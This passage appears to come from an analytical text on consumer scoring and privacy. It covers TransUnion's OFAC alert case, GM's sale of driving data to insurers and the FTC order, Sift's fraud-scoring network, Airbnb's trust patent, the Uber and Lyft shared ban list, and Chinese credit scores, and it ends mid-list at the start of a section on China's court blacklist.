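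Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by the Court's three liberals. He argued that courts had long distinguished duties owed to the public from duties owed to an individual. A landowner could sue a trespasser without proving any damage, and the first Congress let copyright holders collect fixed sums without showing a loss. The FCRA's duty of accuracy is owed to the person the report describes, so Thomas considered a breach enough for that person to sue. The majority replied that, by this reasoning, Congress could give every American a personal right to clean air and to $100 from any company that polluted anywhere in the country.

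Thomas thought the 6,332 class members should win even under the majority's test. Everyone in the class had received a letter linking them to a list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and he considered that plainly harmful. TransUnion had also sent nearly a quarter of the class's alerts to creditors in only seven months. Justice Elena Kagan, in a separate dissent, asked why it was "so speculative" that a company selling credit reports would sell one.

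The Act allowed the plaintiffs to claim for 46 months. If everyone had the same 23% chance of disclosure in each seven-month period, about 80% of the class would have had an alert passed on by the end. The true figure was probably lower, because some people rarely borrow, and because people often ask for their own report when they are about to borrow. Still, the dissenters seem right that the risk was substantial. The majority had a stronger argument about proof. The plaintiffs' lawyers could have contacted class members and asked about credit applications outside the seven months, but they relied on inference.

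### People who cannot see the flag

The ruling offers little to people who do not know they have been flagged, because they cannot seek an injunction or ask the bureau to correct the alert. They can claim damages once a lender has seen it, but by then they may have lost the loan. The FCRA requires employers, but not lenders, to give applicants a copy of the report before rejecting them, so borrowers usually learn of a bad entry afterwards. Ramirez found out immediately only because the salesman told him.

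In 2011 even careful people could miss the alert, because TransUnion removed it from the report it sent them. A second letter did mention the match, so the majority treated the omission as a defect in the letters' format. It found no evidence that anyone except Ramirez had been confused, or would have asked for a correction if the format had been right, so only he could sue over the two disclosure claims. Thomas pointed out that neither letter told people that their credit report carried an alert.

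The decision also weakens a bureau's financial incentive to keep its internal files accurate. The Ninth Circuit's award came to about $4,921 per person, or about $40 million for all 8,185 people. At that rate, limiting the award to the 1,853 people with standing would have reduced it to about $9 million, although TransUnion had matched all the names in the same careless way. Article III does not bind state courts, so some people may be able to sue there. Regulators can also act before a bureau passes on a false match.

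### The settlement and later matching practice

The case went back to the trial court, where TransUnion threatened to ask for the class to be broken up. The two sides settled for $9 million, and the Northern District of California approved the settlement on 15 December 2022 (*Ramirez v. Trans Union, LLC*, 2022). The 1,853 people qualified automatically for payments that the court expected to exceed $2,200 each. Clough (2022) reported in *TransUnion's $9M FCRA Deal Yields $4.2M Atty Fees* that lawyers received $4.2 million of the fund.

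The other 6,332 could claim a share if they showed that TransUnion had passed on their alert during the seven months in 2011. Of the 305 who tried, 147 succeeded, so the agreed figure of 1,853 was probably too low. The true number may be higher than even these successful claims suggest, because people had to find evidence of a credit check from eleven years earlier.

TransUnion began showing the alerts on consumers' own copies in July 2011, and Accuity improved its software further in 2013. In 2017 the three national bureaus began requiring an address, plus a Social Security number or date of birth, before adding court judgments and other public records to a credit report. Complaints about sanctions alerts continued. One man alleged that an April 2020 TransUnion report linked him to two entries on the sanctions list although his name matched nobody on it, according to ClassAction.org's *Trans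 Union Facing Class Action Over Alleged Inclusion of Inaccurate Terrorist Watch List Info on Consumer Reports*. CoreLogic, another company that sells consumer reports, agreed to a $58.5 million settlement in a similar case. Berger Montague, the law firm that brought the case, says CoreLogic matched its client Mario Fernandez by name despite a different birth date, and left the result off the copy of the report it gave him.

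In 2021, the CFPB issued an opinion that a company violates the FCRA if it matches records to people by name alone. The CFPB withdrew the opinion on 12 May 2025, but the 2010 ruling in Cortez's case still stands.

TransUnion still sells the alert. Its *Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) FAQs* describes the alert as a possible match with a consumer's "personal information", without specifying whether that includes a date of birth. TransUnion's contracts now forbid customers to reject someone because of an alert, and the company advises them to verify the person's identity first. If the Nissan salesman had done so, he could have cleared Ramirez by comparing the birth dates in front of him. Anyone who wants an alert removed has to mail a copy of an identity document to TransUnion, which promises an answer within 30 days. Even after the alert is removed, another company can make the same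 match, because the name remains on the Treasury's list.

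## Driving scores sold to car insurers

A consumer report can cost people money even when it is accurate and describes the right person. Between 2016 and 2024, General Motors (GM) offered its American customers Smart Driver, which gave them feedback on their driving. GM also sold the driving data to LexisNexis Risk Solutions and Verisk, two consumer reporting agencies that supply car insurers, and some insurers raised premiums or refused cover because of it. The states that sued GM say it sold data on nearly 10.3 million drivers to these and other companies, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*. Most of the public detail comes from regulators' complaints, which GM settled without admitting the allegations.

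### What the cars recorded

GM cars go online through OnStar, a service that can summon an ambulance after a crash or give directions. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, describes two programs on these cars in its *Complaint*. One logged the car's position every three seconds while the ignition was on. GM extended it to about nine million vehicles and licensed the data to the companies Wejo and later Jacobs for uses such as transport planning and choosing sites for shops.

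The insurance reports came from the other program, which ran only on cars enrolled in Smart Driver. It recorded events such as hard braking, hard acceleration, speeds above 80 mph and driving without a seat belt. Each record included the time, the location, a trip number and the vehicle identification number.

Drivers saw the results in an app, as badges, "streaks" and tips. GM told them that Smart Driver "is not intended as an assessment of your compliance with driving laws". Drivers who thought only they would see this feedback were also creating a record for insurers, which is an example of context collapse.

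### How drivers enrolled

Most people enrolled at the dealership while buying a car. They went through three screens:

1. The first asked them to accept OnStar's terms and GM's privacy statement. Anyone who tried to decline saw a warning that this would switch off all services, including automatic crash response.
2. The second offered Smart Driver together with maintenance and theft alerts. It had a single "accept" button, so a customer who wanted the alerts also had to take Smart Driver.
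3. The third summarised the customer's choices. It listed the notifications and left out Smart Driver.

GM told dealers to describe Smart Driver as one of the notifications that help maintain a car. Dealership employees allegedly received bonuses for enrolling customers, and GM ranked dealerships by enrolment, according to *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (Smalley, 2026).

GM's 2018 privacy statement mentioned "usage based insurance providers" only as companies that GM might share data with if the customer had chosen their service or authorized them to request the data. Even a customer who read the whole document would have concluded that insurers would get no data otherwise.

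### From the car to the premium

GM agreed to supply driving data to Verisk in December 2016 and to LexisNexis in August 2019. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) dates the sales from 2020 and puts GM's earnings from them at about $20 million nationwide. If those sales covered all 10.3 million drivers, GM earned roughly $2 for each.

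Both agencies wanted the data for a product that would rate drivers for insurers. Neither complaint describes the formula, so it is unclear whether the ratings used a learned model. The events came from simple triggers, such as the 80 mph threshold. Verisk's contract barred GM from sending precise locations. LexisNexis received them, including where people parked, but did not use them in its ratings.

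A typical report covered six months of driving, and LexisNexis's version listed every event with its date and time. Some insurers that consulted the reports refused or cancelled policies, and others charged more. One driver complained to GM, "I pay you, now you're making me pay more to my insurance company." Many drivers learned of the reports only when their insurer sent the notice that federal law requires when a consumer report is used against someone.

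There is little evidence on how sharing driving data affected premiums. Volvoikar (2026) reports that one driver, Temeika Clay, had her premium rise by 80% after GM shared 603 records of her driving. This is a single case, and premiums also rise for other reasons. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM* (2026) states that insurers used the data in part to set rates for many drivers, and that some paid more. The FTC's complaint does not give an average change in premiums or estimate how many drivers paid less.

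The New York Times reported on the sales in March 2024. GM stopped supplying driving data to LexisNexis and Verisk that month and ended Smart Driver in June.

### The FTC's complaint and order

The FTC announced its case against GM in January 2025. It called the collection and sale of the data unfair because GM had not obtained proper consent and drivers could not avoid an injury they did not know about. It also called GM's description of Smart Driver deceptive because GM presented the feature as a self-assessment tool and did not disclose the sales. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that GM said it had already ended Smart Driver and that its commitments went "above and beyond existing law". The Commission approved the final order 2-0 and announced it on 14 January 2026.

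The FTC's *Decision and Order* lasts 20 years. Throughout, GM needs a driver's consent before it collects, uses or shares location or behaviour data, except for purposes such as emergencies, legal demands and vehicle repairs. For the first five years, GM may not disclose this data to any consumer reporting agency, even if the driver agrees. The request for consent must be separate from the privacy policy and explain what data GM will collect, why, who will receive it and how to withdraw. Each unrelated service needs a separate consent, which rules out the shared button on the second screen. GM also may not make a car work worse because its owner refused consent, unless the affected function technically requires the data.

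The order protects location data and a list of driving events, such as hard braking and late-night driving, including any that an algorithm generates. Driving scores are not on the list, so it is unclear whether the five-year ban would stop GM from selling a score instead of the underlying events. Under Nissenbaum's account of higher-order data, such a sale would be a new flow of information.

The order does less about data that had already left GM. GM must delete most of its own old records and ask the companies that bought them to do the same. GM may not send a company anything more until that company confirms it received the request, but the company can do so without deleting anything. The order does not bind LexisNexis, Verisk or the insurers, and it does not require anyone to recalculate a premium. The FTC told one commenter that a Supreme Court ruling prevented it from obtaining money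 for drivers.

Smalley reports that the states allege GM wrongly told more than 370,000 customers that they were not enrolled in Smart Driver and that it was not monitoring them. GM later removed them from the program without telling them about the mistake. It allegedly did not withdraw their data from the agencies and insurers, so the data stayed in use there after their enrolment ended.

In other cases, GM agreed to pay $12.75 million in California in May 2026 and $220 million to 35 other states and the District of Columbia that October, according to Claims Journal's *GM Paying $220 Million to Settle Allegations It Violated Driver Privacy* (2026). Drivers are also suing LexisNexis and Verisk. Bloomberg Law's *GM, Analytics Firms Fail to Shake Lawsuit Over Drivers' Data* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Georgia let their Fair Credit Reporting Act claims proceed in April 2026. Legal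 Dive reported that Verisk had signed similar data deals with Honda and Hyundai, so the suit could affect more than GM's customers.

### The same data, sent by the driver

Two trade associations, one for insurers and one for data companies, asked the FTC to drop the five-year ban. They argued that it would harm consumers, burden smaller insurers, and limit competition in usage-based insurance, where the premium depends on how someone drives. The FTC (2026) replied in its letters to commenters that GM's misrepresentations justified the ban. It added that GM's customers could still get a discount by sending their driving data straight to an insurer, through a phone app or a device in the car.

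The insurer can therefore end up with much the same information about the same person by either route.

| Parameter | Smart Driver | Insurer's own program |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The driver | The driver |
| Sender | GM, then LexisNexis or Verisk | The driver, through an app or device |
| Recipient | The insurer | The insurer |
| Information type | Braking, acceleration, speed | Braking, acceleration, speed |
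| Transmission principle | Sale without the driver's knowledge | The driver's choice, in return for a possible discount |

The sender and the transmission principle both differ, but the transmission principle matters more. If a driver asked GM to send her record to an insurer, there would be little to object to, even though GM would be the sender. GM's privacy statement had promised that arrangement. But if an insurer offered a free navigation app and secretly used it to set premiums, the practice would be objectionable even with the data coming straight from the driver's phone.

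The order largely follows this reasoning, because it lets GM share driving data with consumer reporting agencies again after five years if drivers consent. Until then, it blocks some sharing that drivers might welcome. A careful driver cannot have GM send her record to LexisNexis so that several insurers can give her quotes, and a small insurer without its own app may find it harder to compete for her business. The FTC defends the ban as a response to GM's conduct, which is reasonable, but the ban would be harder to defend as a general rule for carmakers that had properly asked drivers for consent.

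The data companies' association also argued that the ban deprives people of their rights under the FCRA. The argument has some merit, because drivers can see and dispute a consumer report, but the Act generally does not cover what an insurer learns from its own dealings with a customer. Drivers who share data directly with an insurer have more control at the start but may have fewer legal rights afterwards.

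Consent can also lose much of its value if refusing becomes expensive. Suppose an insurer has four equal groups of drivers whose claims cost an average of $600, $800, $1,000 and $1,200 a year, and it charges exactly what it expects to pay out. Without driving data, everyone pays $900. If the two safest groups share their data, they pay $600 and $800, and the price for everyone else rises to $1,100. The third group can now save $100 by sharing, and once it does, anyone who still refuses pays $1,200. For a driver in the safest group who keeps her data private, that is twice what her driving costs the insurer. All the drivers who shared their data agreed to do so, but those who shared later had much less freedom to refuse than those who shared first.

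### How well the records measure risk

The argument for using driving data is that the usual alternatives are cruder. Insurers commonly set prices by age, address and, in many states, credit history, so a careful 19-year-old pays for the crashes of other 19-year-olds. Speeding and hard braking are closer to the causes of crashes and could plausibly predict claims better than many of these proxies. Insurers such as Allstate, Progressive and Geico say that monitoring rewards good driving with lower premiums, according to Claims Journal. The FTC's complaint does not compare the driving records with drivers' later claims, which it did not need to do because the case was about consent and disclosure.

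Even if the records predict claims well, insurers can use hidden data only to sort drivers by risk, not to encourage safer driving. Badges may have led some people to brake more gently, but the prospect of a lower premium could not have, because drivers did not know about it.

The records also leave out much of what happened on a trip. Someone who brakes hard because a child has run into the road produces the same kind of entry as someone who brakes hard because they were following too closely. A fixed 80 mph trigger catches a driver doing 82 on a Texas toll road with a limit of 85, but not one doing 60 past a school. Counts of events mean little without the distance driven. Thirty hard stops in six months is three per 1,000 miles for someone who drove 10,000 miles, but thirty for someone who drove 1,000. Verisk's contract did include mileage, so a careful rating could have adjusted for this.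 Because the agencies linked events to people through the vehicle identification number, a teenager who borrowed a parent's car could have worsened the parent's record.

Drivers can request their reports from both companies, according to the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office, and the FCRA lets them dispute errors. But few people would have thought to ask before their premium went up, and hardly anyone keeps a separate record of their own braking. The driver who avoided the child also could not call the entry false, because she did brake hard.

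### California's limits on use

California law forbids insurers to set premiums using driving data. GM still sold the records of hundreds of thousands of Californians, but insurers ordered no reports on them, and the state's investigators found that no premiums rose as a result. The California Attorney General considers the law the likely reason. The comparison with other states is informal, but it suggests that restricting how recipients use data can prevent financial harm even when the sender breaks the rules. The law did not protect the drivers' privacy, and it also stops careful Californians from earning a discount by choosing to share their data.

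California challenged the sale itself under purpose limitation, the rule that a company may not collect data for one purpose and then use it for an incompatible one. The state's privacy law allows a new purpose only if the company has disclosed it and it is "compatible with the context" in which the company collected the data. GM had disclosed nothing about insurance. California argues in its complaint that disclosure alone would probably not have been enough, because rating drivers for insurers is unrelated to providing the OnStar services that customers had requested.

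GM's own 2019 privacy policy similarly required staff to handle personal information in a way "consistent with the context of collection" and to assess privacy risks in writing. When investigators asked for an assessment of the original decision to sell driving data to LexisNexis and Verisk, GM could not produce one.

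## Trust scores shared among online platforms

Online shops, marketplaces and payment apps also send customer records to outside companies, usually to catch fraud. One of these companies, San Francisco-based Sift, reports more than 700 client brands, including Hertz, Yelp and Poshmark, and over a trillion events a year (Sift, 2026). When someone logs in or places an order with a client, Sift returns a score that helps the client decide whether to allow it. Most customers have never heard of Sift, so a person whose order fails can't tell whether the cause was something they did at that shop or something that happened at another business.

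### How a fraud-scoring network works

Sift (2025) describes its system in *How Sift Works*, an e-book for businesses. The main steps are:

1. The client sends Sift a record of each event, such as a login, an order or a review. Code on the client's website or app also collects details of the customer's device.
2. Sift turns the record into features, the measurable inputs to a model. It has more than 16,000, such as the number of orders in the past hour or the number of vowels in an email address.
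3. Several machine-learning models combine the features into a score from 0 to 100, where a higher number means that fraud is more likely.
4. The client's own rules then accept the order, ask for more proof of identity, send it to staff for review or block it.
5. Staff can label the customer "Looks Bad" or "Looks OK", and the models learn from these labels.

Some of Sift's models learn from one client's data and others from all clients' data. Sift (2025) says in a guide for consumers that its "cohort" models pool data from similar businesses, such as those in one industry. Sift also builds separate models for payment fraud, stolen accounts, fake accounts and spam, which should limit how far a label for one kind of misconduct counts as evidence of another.

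The argument for pooling data is that a single business sees too little. Suppose a thief tests a stolen card with one small purchase on each of 20 websites. Each site sees one ordinary order, but a vendor that serves all 20 sees the same card 20 times. Sift's *The Fraud Platform* says more generally that people who are new to a client are often already known to Sift. Honest customers benefit too, because cards stolen from them become harder to use and shops can skip extra checks on people with a good history.

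This is a strong argument for sharing evidence of card testing, but a weaker one for extending suspicion to a suspect's contacts. In an example from the e-book, Fred has a high score and Bill has used the same device, so Sift rescores Bill "since he's probably a fraudster, too". But Fred and Bill could be brothers who share a tablet. Neither guide gives a false alarm rate, so it is hard to tell how often such guesses are wrong.

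### How far one client's label affects another's score

Sift's documents show that a label from one client can affect a person's score at another, but not by how much. According to the e-book, transactions that a client's staff have reviewed influence "risk analysis across the network". One of the features is the number of times clients anywhere in the network have labelled an IP address, which identifies an internet connection, as fraudulent. In 2019 Sift's chief executive, Jason Tan, gave a similar example to Kashmir Hill of The New York Times, whose article the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran as *I got access to my secret consumer score. Now you can, too*. Tan explained that if someone ordered on Yelp with a stolen card, Sift could flag the device they had used when it turned up on Airbnb.

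Sift also says in a blog post that it scores interactions, not people, and that scores are "never shared across customers". This can be consistent with its other statements. Airbnb would not see the score that Yelp received, but Yelp's label could still be one of the inputs when Sift calculated a new score for Airbnb.

A label does not carry a fixed penalty. Sift explains on a help page that "Looks Bad" adds no points, and that a customer's score might fall from 95 to 93 afterwards because the model has learned from other events in the meantime. The page covers only the model for the client that set the label.

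One user's bad label probably affects other users' scores more when fewer people share the detail that links them. Sift converts details such as postcodes into fraud rates, meaning the share of known users with that detail who were fraudulent. If five known users have shared a device and none has a bad label, labelling one of them raises the device's fraud rate from 0% to 20%. In a postcode with 10,000 known users, 100 of them fraudulent, one more label raises the rate only from 1% to 1.01%. Even the device's rate would be one feature among thousands, and Sift does not publish the weights.

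Sift claims that network data give its predictions a 30% "lift", which it defines as a reduction in the variance of error. This is the closest thing to a measurement of how much one client's label affects another client's scores, but it is an overall figure, and a single label could matter much more or much less to the person it describes. The figure may also be old, since the e-book is dated 2025 but says that Sift has collected data for "more than six years", and the company began in 2011. Sift could measure the effect directly by scoring the same orders for one client before and after another client changed a label, and publishing the difference.

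Since 2025, clients have also been able to see some of this history. Sift's *Identity Trust XD* (2025) advertises a profile of each person across the network, including blocked orders, failed transactions, "past risk assessments" and chargebacks (card payments that a bank has reversed). Levi (2025), in *Identity Trust XD in Action*, adds that the profile shows fraud teams when someone has accounts on other platforms. Sharing this history could make one mistake look like several. If a shop wrongly blocks an order, a second shop may see the block and refuse the same customer. A third would then see two blocks that both came from the first error.

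### Access and correction

In the summer of 2019, Sift began giving people their files on request, even where no law required it. Hill's file was more than 400 pages long and contained every message Hill had sent to Airbnb hosts, years of Yelp delivery orders, and a log of each time Hill had opened the app of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. The file had no overall score, but many entries had percentages for categories such as "normal" or "fraud". Tan said that few people had asked for their files.

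The article changed that. Ethan Wolff-Mann, a finance writer, described in HuffPost how he requested his file that November and got an automatic reply about a high volume of requests. Sift's identity-checking contractor then asked him for a government ID, a selfie, and another photograph in which he looked "surprised or shocked". More than two weeks later, he still had not received the file.

People's access to their Sift data now depends on where they live. Sift's *Service Privacy Notice* (2025) directs Americans to send requests under state privacy laws to the businesses they dealt with, because Sift considers itself a processor acting for those businesses. Hill would now have to contact Airbnb, Yelp and Coinbase separately, and would first have to know that they used Sift. People in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland can ask Sift directly for a copy, a correction or a human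 review of an automated decision. Even there, Sift may keep data after a deletion request to protect the accuracy of its models.

Sift also tells people to contest a blocked order with the business that blocked it. If the business agrees that the order was legitimate, its feedback goes into Sift's models. According to Sift's *Does changing a decision from bad to good make sense?*, a changed label affects all later scores for that customer and for anyone linked to them. This correction is broader than most people in the earlier cases could get, but the customer has to find the business that supplied the label. If one shop's label causes trouble at another, the second shop can accept the order and send its own favourable label, but the first shop's label presumably remains. Sift could reasonably keep its formula secret, since publishing it would help thieves, and still tell a blocked customer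 which business had supplied a bad label.

### Airbnb's trustworthiness patent

In February 2020 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that Airbnb secretly rated its customers. EPIC's *In re Airbnb* relies heavily on a patent for software that collects what it can find about a person online and estimates traits such as neuroticism, narcissism and psychopathy. The factors the software would count as negative include sex work, involvement with drugs or alcohol, civil lawsuits and "online content with negative language". It would also adjust a person's score according to the scores of people they know.

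Baveja, Dalvi and Das Sarma (2015), in *Determining trustworthiness and compatibility of a person*, patented the method for Trooly, a background-check start-up that Airbnb did not yet own. Their patent shows what they thought they could build. Airbnb confirmed two years later that it was buying Trooly, according to *Airbnb to Buy a Startup That Does Background Checks* (Vanian, 2017). Baveja and colleagues obtained a related patent for Airbnb itself in 2021. Airbnb told the Evening Standard that the patent continued work begun after it acquired Trooly, but declined to comment on its uses, according to AccomNews' *Neurotic, narcissistic?* (2020).

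In its investigation *Is Airbnb using an algorithm to ban users from the platform?*, the Australian consumer group CHOICE says the updates to the patent suggest that Airbnb is using the software. The updates are weak evidence, since companies also maintain patents to keep competitors out. Airbnb's privacy policy and its emails to banned customers are better evidence, but they support only part of EPIC's account.

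| Practice | In the patent | At Airbnb |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring guests before a stay | Yes | Yes, according to its privacy policy |
| Using activity outside Airbnb | Yes, including blogs and social media | The policy allows it, and one ban cited online adverts |
| Inferring personality traits | Yes | Not shown |
| Adjusting a score for a person's contacts | Yes | Not shown |

EPIC argued that the ratings were unfair because guests could neither understand nor challenge them, and that the ratings were consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The second argument is incomplete because the Act covers businesses that supply reports to third parties, and EPIC's summary of its complaint does not name anyone who receives scores from Airbnb. EPIC's case page lists no decision by the FTC.

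The causes of some well-documented bans are unclear. Renae Macheda told CHOICE that she had only good reviews and had never had a dispute with a host. When she tried to book accommodation in Sydney, she found that Airbnb had closed her account. The company's email said it had reviewed her case thoroughly, but it gave no reason and offered no further help. Her case does not show that a trust score was involved.

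Airbnb banned a Melbourne masseur, whom CHOICE calls Rick Andrews, when he was trying to book a holiday. He had good reviews from dozens of stays. Airbnb wrote that a security review had linked his account to "online ads for adult services". Scarlet Alliance, which represents Australian sex workers, reports many similar bans. Airbnb may have used a machine-learning model to find the ads, but matching a phone number would have been enough.

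Andrews's ban is the clearest example here of information crossing between contexts. He had placed adverts to find clients, and Airbnb used them to decide whether he could rent a room. Airbnb has a legitimate interest in stopping guests from running a business in a host's home, but the email did not accuse him of doing so. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called this "crossing of contexts" a real problem and compared it to the Chinese system in which unpaid fines can keep someone off a train.

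### The list that Uber and Lyft share

Since March 2021, Uber and Lyft have openly shared the names of drivers they banned for the most serious incidents, through their Industry Sharing Safety Program. *Sharing to Build a Safer Industry* (West, 2021) lists the grounds as the five most serious categories in a standard classification of sexual misconduct, plus fatal physical assaults. HireRight, a background-check firm, holds the data and matches drivers between companies. Neither company mentions a learned model. The programme is open to other transport and delivery companies, including those that deliver groceries and restaurant meals (Fortune, 2021).

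A driver can be listed without a conviction or a criminal charge. HireRight's *What is the Industry Sharing Safety Program?* sets the standard at "credible allegations", and the company that received the complaint decides alone whether an allegation is credible. HireRight never sees the complaint. Lyft defends this by arguing that victims rarely report sexual assault to the police, so ordinary background checks miss it. Without a shared list, a driver whom Uber removed for assault could be driving for Lyft soon afterwards.

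The programme raises few objections under contextual integrity, because both companies use the information to protect passengers. The difficulty is deciding how much evidence to require. A credible allegation may be enough for one company to remove a driver, particularly if a driver removed by mistake can find similar work elsewhere. When its competitors act on the same finding, a mistake can shut the driver out of the whole trade, although the evidence is no stronger.

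Appeals are also divided between companies. A driver can dispute an inaccurate or incomplete report with HireRight, but HireRight cannot reinstate drivers and refers questions about the incident to the company that reported it. Consumer Attorneys' *How to Dispute a SambaSafety (Safety Holdings, Inc.) MVR Report*, a law firm's guide, cites a survey of nearly 350 New York drivers whom Uber or Lyft had removed. Of the Lyft drivers, 76% said they had no advance notice. Nearly all the drivers had tried to appeal, but more than 90% remained locked out. The survey covered removals for any reason, and drivers who had won their appeals may have been less likely to respond.

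Uber and Lyft did not say at the launch how many drivers they expected to list, and no count appears to have been published since. Uber's *US Safety Report* states that 99.9998% of 1.8 billion trips in 2021 and 2022 ended without a critical safety incident, which leaves about 3,600 trips. That figure gives a rough sense of scale but does not estimate the list's size, since drivers can be victims too and some incidents may not have led to a ban. The US Government Accountability Office's *Rideshare and Taxi Safety* (2026) found that the available data on assaults in these services are incomplete. It is therefore impossible to say how many assaults the programme has prevented or how many drivers it has wrongly excluded.

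### When a score affects prices

Companies also score customers to estimate how much they will spend. In *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination* (2022), an article on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, the economists Alessandro Bonatti and Gonzalo Cisternas model what happens when such a score follows someone from one firm to the next.

In the model, each firm sets its price after seeing a score based on imperfect signals of a consumer's past purchases. People willing to pay a lot today are likely to be willing tomorrow, so a large purchase raises the score and the next firm charges more. Consumers who don't know that their purchases affect later prices always lose, and they lose more as the signals become more accurate. Reducing their history to a single number doesn't protect them, because the number can predict their willingness to pay as well as the full history can.

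Consumers who know about the link can buy less to keep their score down, which forces the first firm to lower its price. Suppose a woman would buy 10 units of a product if it were free, and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. A seller with no costs earns the most by charging $5, and she buys five. Now suppose each unit she buys today will raise tomorrow's price by 50 cents, and she expects to buy four units tomorrow. Each unit she buys today then costs her an extra $2 tomorrow, so she behaves as if the price were $2 higher. The seller's best price falls to $4, and she buys four. She saves $4 on those units but gives up a fifth that was worth about 50 cents more to her than its old price, so she gains $3.50 today. She comes out ahead overall if the score adds less than $3.50 to what she pays tomorrow.

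Firms can respond by giving old purchases more weight than accurate prediction would justify. Today's purchase then has less effect on the next price, so people have less reason to hold back and their purchases reveal more. The result also depends on whether people can see their scores. If the score is hidden, a consumer takes a high price as a sign that her score is high and that prices will stay high. She expects to buy little later, so she has less reason to hold back now for a later discount, and firms can charge more. Consumers who know that hidden scores exist can be worse off than those who don't.

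Bonatti and Cisternas deliberately left out any value that data collection creates, such as less fraud, so their model cannot show whether scoring is harmful overall. It also does not measure how often firms set prices this way. It does suggest that telling people scores exist, without letting them see their own, could make matters worse.

### Credit, hiring and airports

There is no public evidence that Sift's scores decide loans, job applications or airport security checks. Sift's contracts bar clients from using its services to judge creditworthiness or eligibility for credit, insurance, housing or employment. The ban probably helps keep the scores outside the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which would give people stronger rights to see and dispute them.

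The contract still allows some uses with serious consequences. Sift's clients include financial technology companies, and according to its privacy notice, some clients use its information to check identities and comply with anti-money-laundering rules. A bad label could therefore make it harder to use a payment account, even if it never affected a loan. Alaska Airlines is also a client, so a high score might stop someone from buying a ticket online, but nothing connects these scores to government screening at the airport.

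The Uber and Lyft list affects decisions about work by design. A driver on it may lose income from a company that has never received a complaint about them.

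## Credit scores and court blacklists in Chinese travel

Weatherall compared Airbnb's bans with a Chinese system in which unpaid fines can keep someone off a train. That system relies on a court list of people who have defied a judgment. Foreign reports often describe this list, a private credit score and experiments by city governments as a single score that the state gives every citizen. People often use that description to explain the European ban on social scoring.

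China has no single national score for citizens. Shazeda Ahmed, who has studied these systems in China, called the idea a myth in Stanford HAI's *HAI Fellow Shazeda Ahmed* (2020). Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) reported that new government guidelines in March 2025 did not create one. *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (Backer, 2026) translates a plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, to grade enterprises, rather than citizens, from A to D.

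| | Who produces it | What it records | Typical consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sesame Credit | Ant Financial, Alibaba's payment affiliate | Spending, bill payments, property, acquaintances' scores | Waived deposits, less paperwork for some visas |
| Judgment defaulter list | The courts | Refusal to obey a court judgment | No plane or high-speed train tickets, among other limits |
| City scores | Some local governments | For example, tax and social insurance payments | Faster processing of licences |

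According to Ahmed, most people in the cities with their own scores do not know that the scores exist.

### Sesame scores and visa applications

Sesame Credit rates people from 350 to 950, according to *China have good credit score get foreign visa expeditiously*, an article by BIIA, a trade association for business information companies. By June 2017 it had rated about 100 million users on about 100 sets of payment-related data, according to Caixin's *Ant Financial Ups Travel Benefits for ‘Creditworthy’ Individuals* (2017). Online spending, punctual bill payments, trips booked with Alipay, city of residence and ownership of a house or car carried extra weight, and acquaintances' scores also counted. Citizen Lab's *Cashless Society, Cached Data* (2017) cites a Chinese news report that frequent changes of address lowered the score. Ant Financial did not explain the formula, and a spokesperson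 told Caixin that the algorithms were "beyond the realm of advanced mathematics".

That month Ant announced that high scorers could leave bank records out of some visa applications. A visa to Luxembourg normally required three months of records, and a five-year, multiple-entry visa to Japan required proof of at least 500,000 yuan (about $73,600) on deposit over the past year. Residents of five eastern provinces who applied through Alibaba's travel-booking business could now skip the records with a score of 700 for Luxembourg or 750 for Japan. Alibaba had offered a simplified application for Singapore since 2015, also at 700 points, but Ant had no figures on how many people had used it.

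The benefit was modest, since a high score replaced only one document and did not guarantee a visa, and applicants with lower scores could still send bank records. But the score and the records measure different things. Someone with 600,000 yuan in savings who rents, moves often and rarely shops online might fall short of 750 points, while a homeowner with prompt payments, well-rated friends and little in the bank might pass. Applicants chose to use their scores, which depended partly on the scores of acquaintances who had not made that choice.

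Wan Cunzhi, who headed the credit information bureau at China's central bank, wanted much tighter limits. He wrote that personal credit ratings "should only be used for risk control in lending activities", and he called Sesame's use of them to waive deposits on shared bicycles an abuse of consumer information. This strict form of purpose limitation seems excessive for bicycle deposits, since a company that waives a deposit is trusting a customer to return its property, much as a lender does. His objection applies better to visas. Wan also told Caixin that the scores were often a poor measure of financial trustworthiness, which would be a problem even in lending.

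### The fast lane at Shenzhen airport

In December 2018 news outlets reported that Shenzhen's airport had opened a faster security lane for passengers with good credit, but disagreed about what "credit" meant. The state broadcaster CGTN, in *Shenzhen airport starts credit-based security check* (2018), described it as passengers' past "safety credit". Passengers could lose points for spreading false safety information, carrying a fake identity document or "seat occupancy", which probably means taking someone else's seat. Nearly 100,000 passengers had used the lane since a pilot began in May.

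Asia Times' *Beijing making it harder for fraudsters to fly the coop* instead described the lane as part of a nationwide score based on tax payments, debts and political views. If that were right, a late loan payment could lead to a longer search at the airport, although paying late is not evidence of whether someone is carrying a weapon. On CGTN's account, the airport used records of conduct in air travel to make a decision about air travel, so there is less reason to object under contextual integrity.

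CGTN's version is more credible because it names specific kinds of misconduct and the government document that lists them, while the national score in the other version does not exist. But CGTN had a reason to make the scheme sound reasonable, and it mentioned "big data technology" without explaining which records the airport collected.

Airports elsewhere later opened similar lanes. Three in Zhejiang province opened theirs in December 2021, mainly for frequent flyers who know and follow the security rules, according to China Daily's *Zhejiang airports open fast pass service for frequent flyers* (2021). In Shanghai, passengers register through a police service inside the Alipay app, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai airports offer convenient security checks* (2025). Sesame Credit also draws on Alipay records, but the use of Alipay for registration does not show that a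 Sesame score decides who qualifies.

### How the court list reached airlines

The Supreme People's Court set up its list in 2013 because many people who won lawsuits could not collect what they were owed. Cases with unsatisfied judgments rose from 3.4 million that year to 4.8 million in 2015, according to a judge cited in Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People’s Court & 43 other central institutions commit to punishing judgment debtors*. The list works in four steps:

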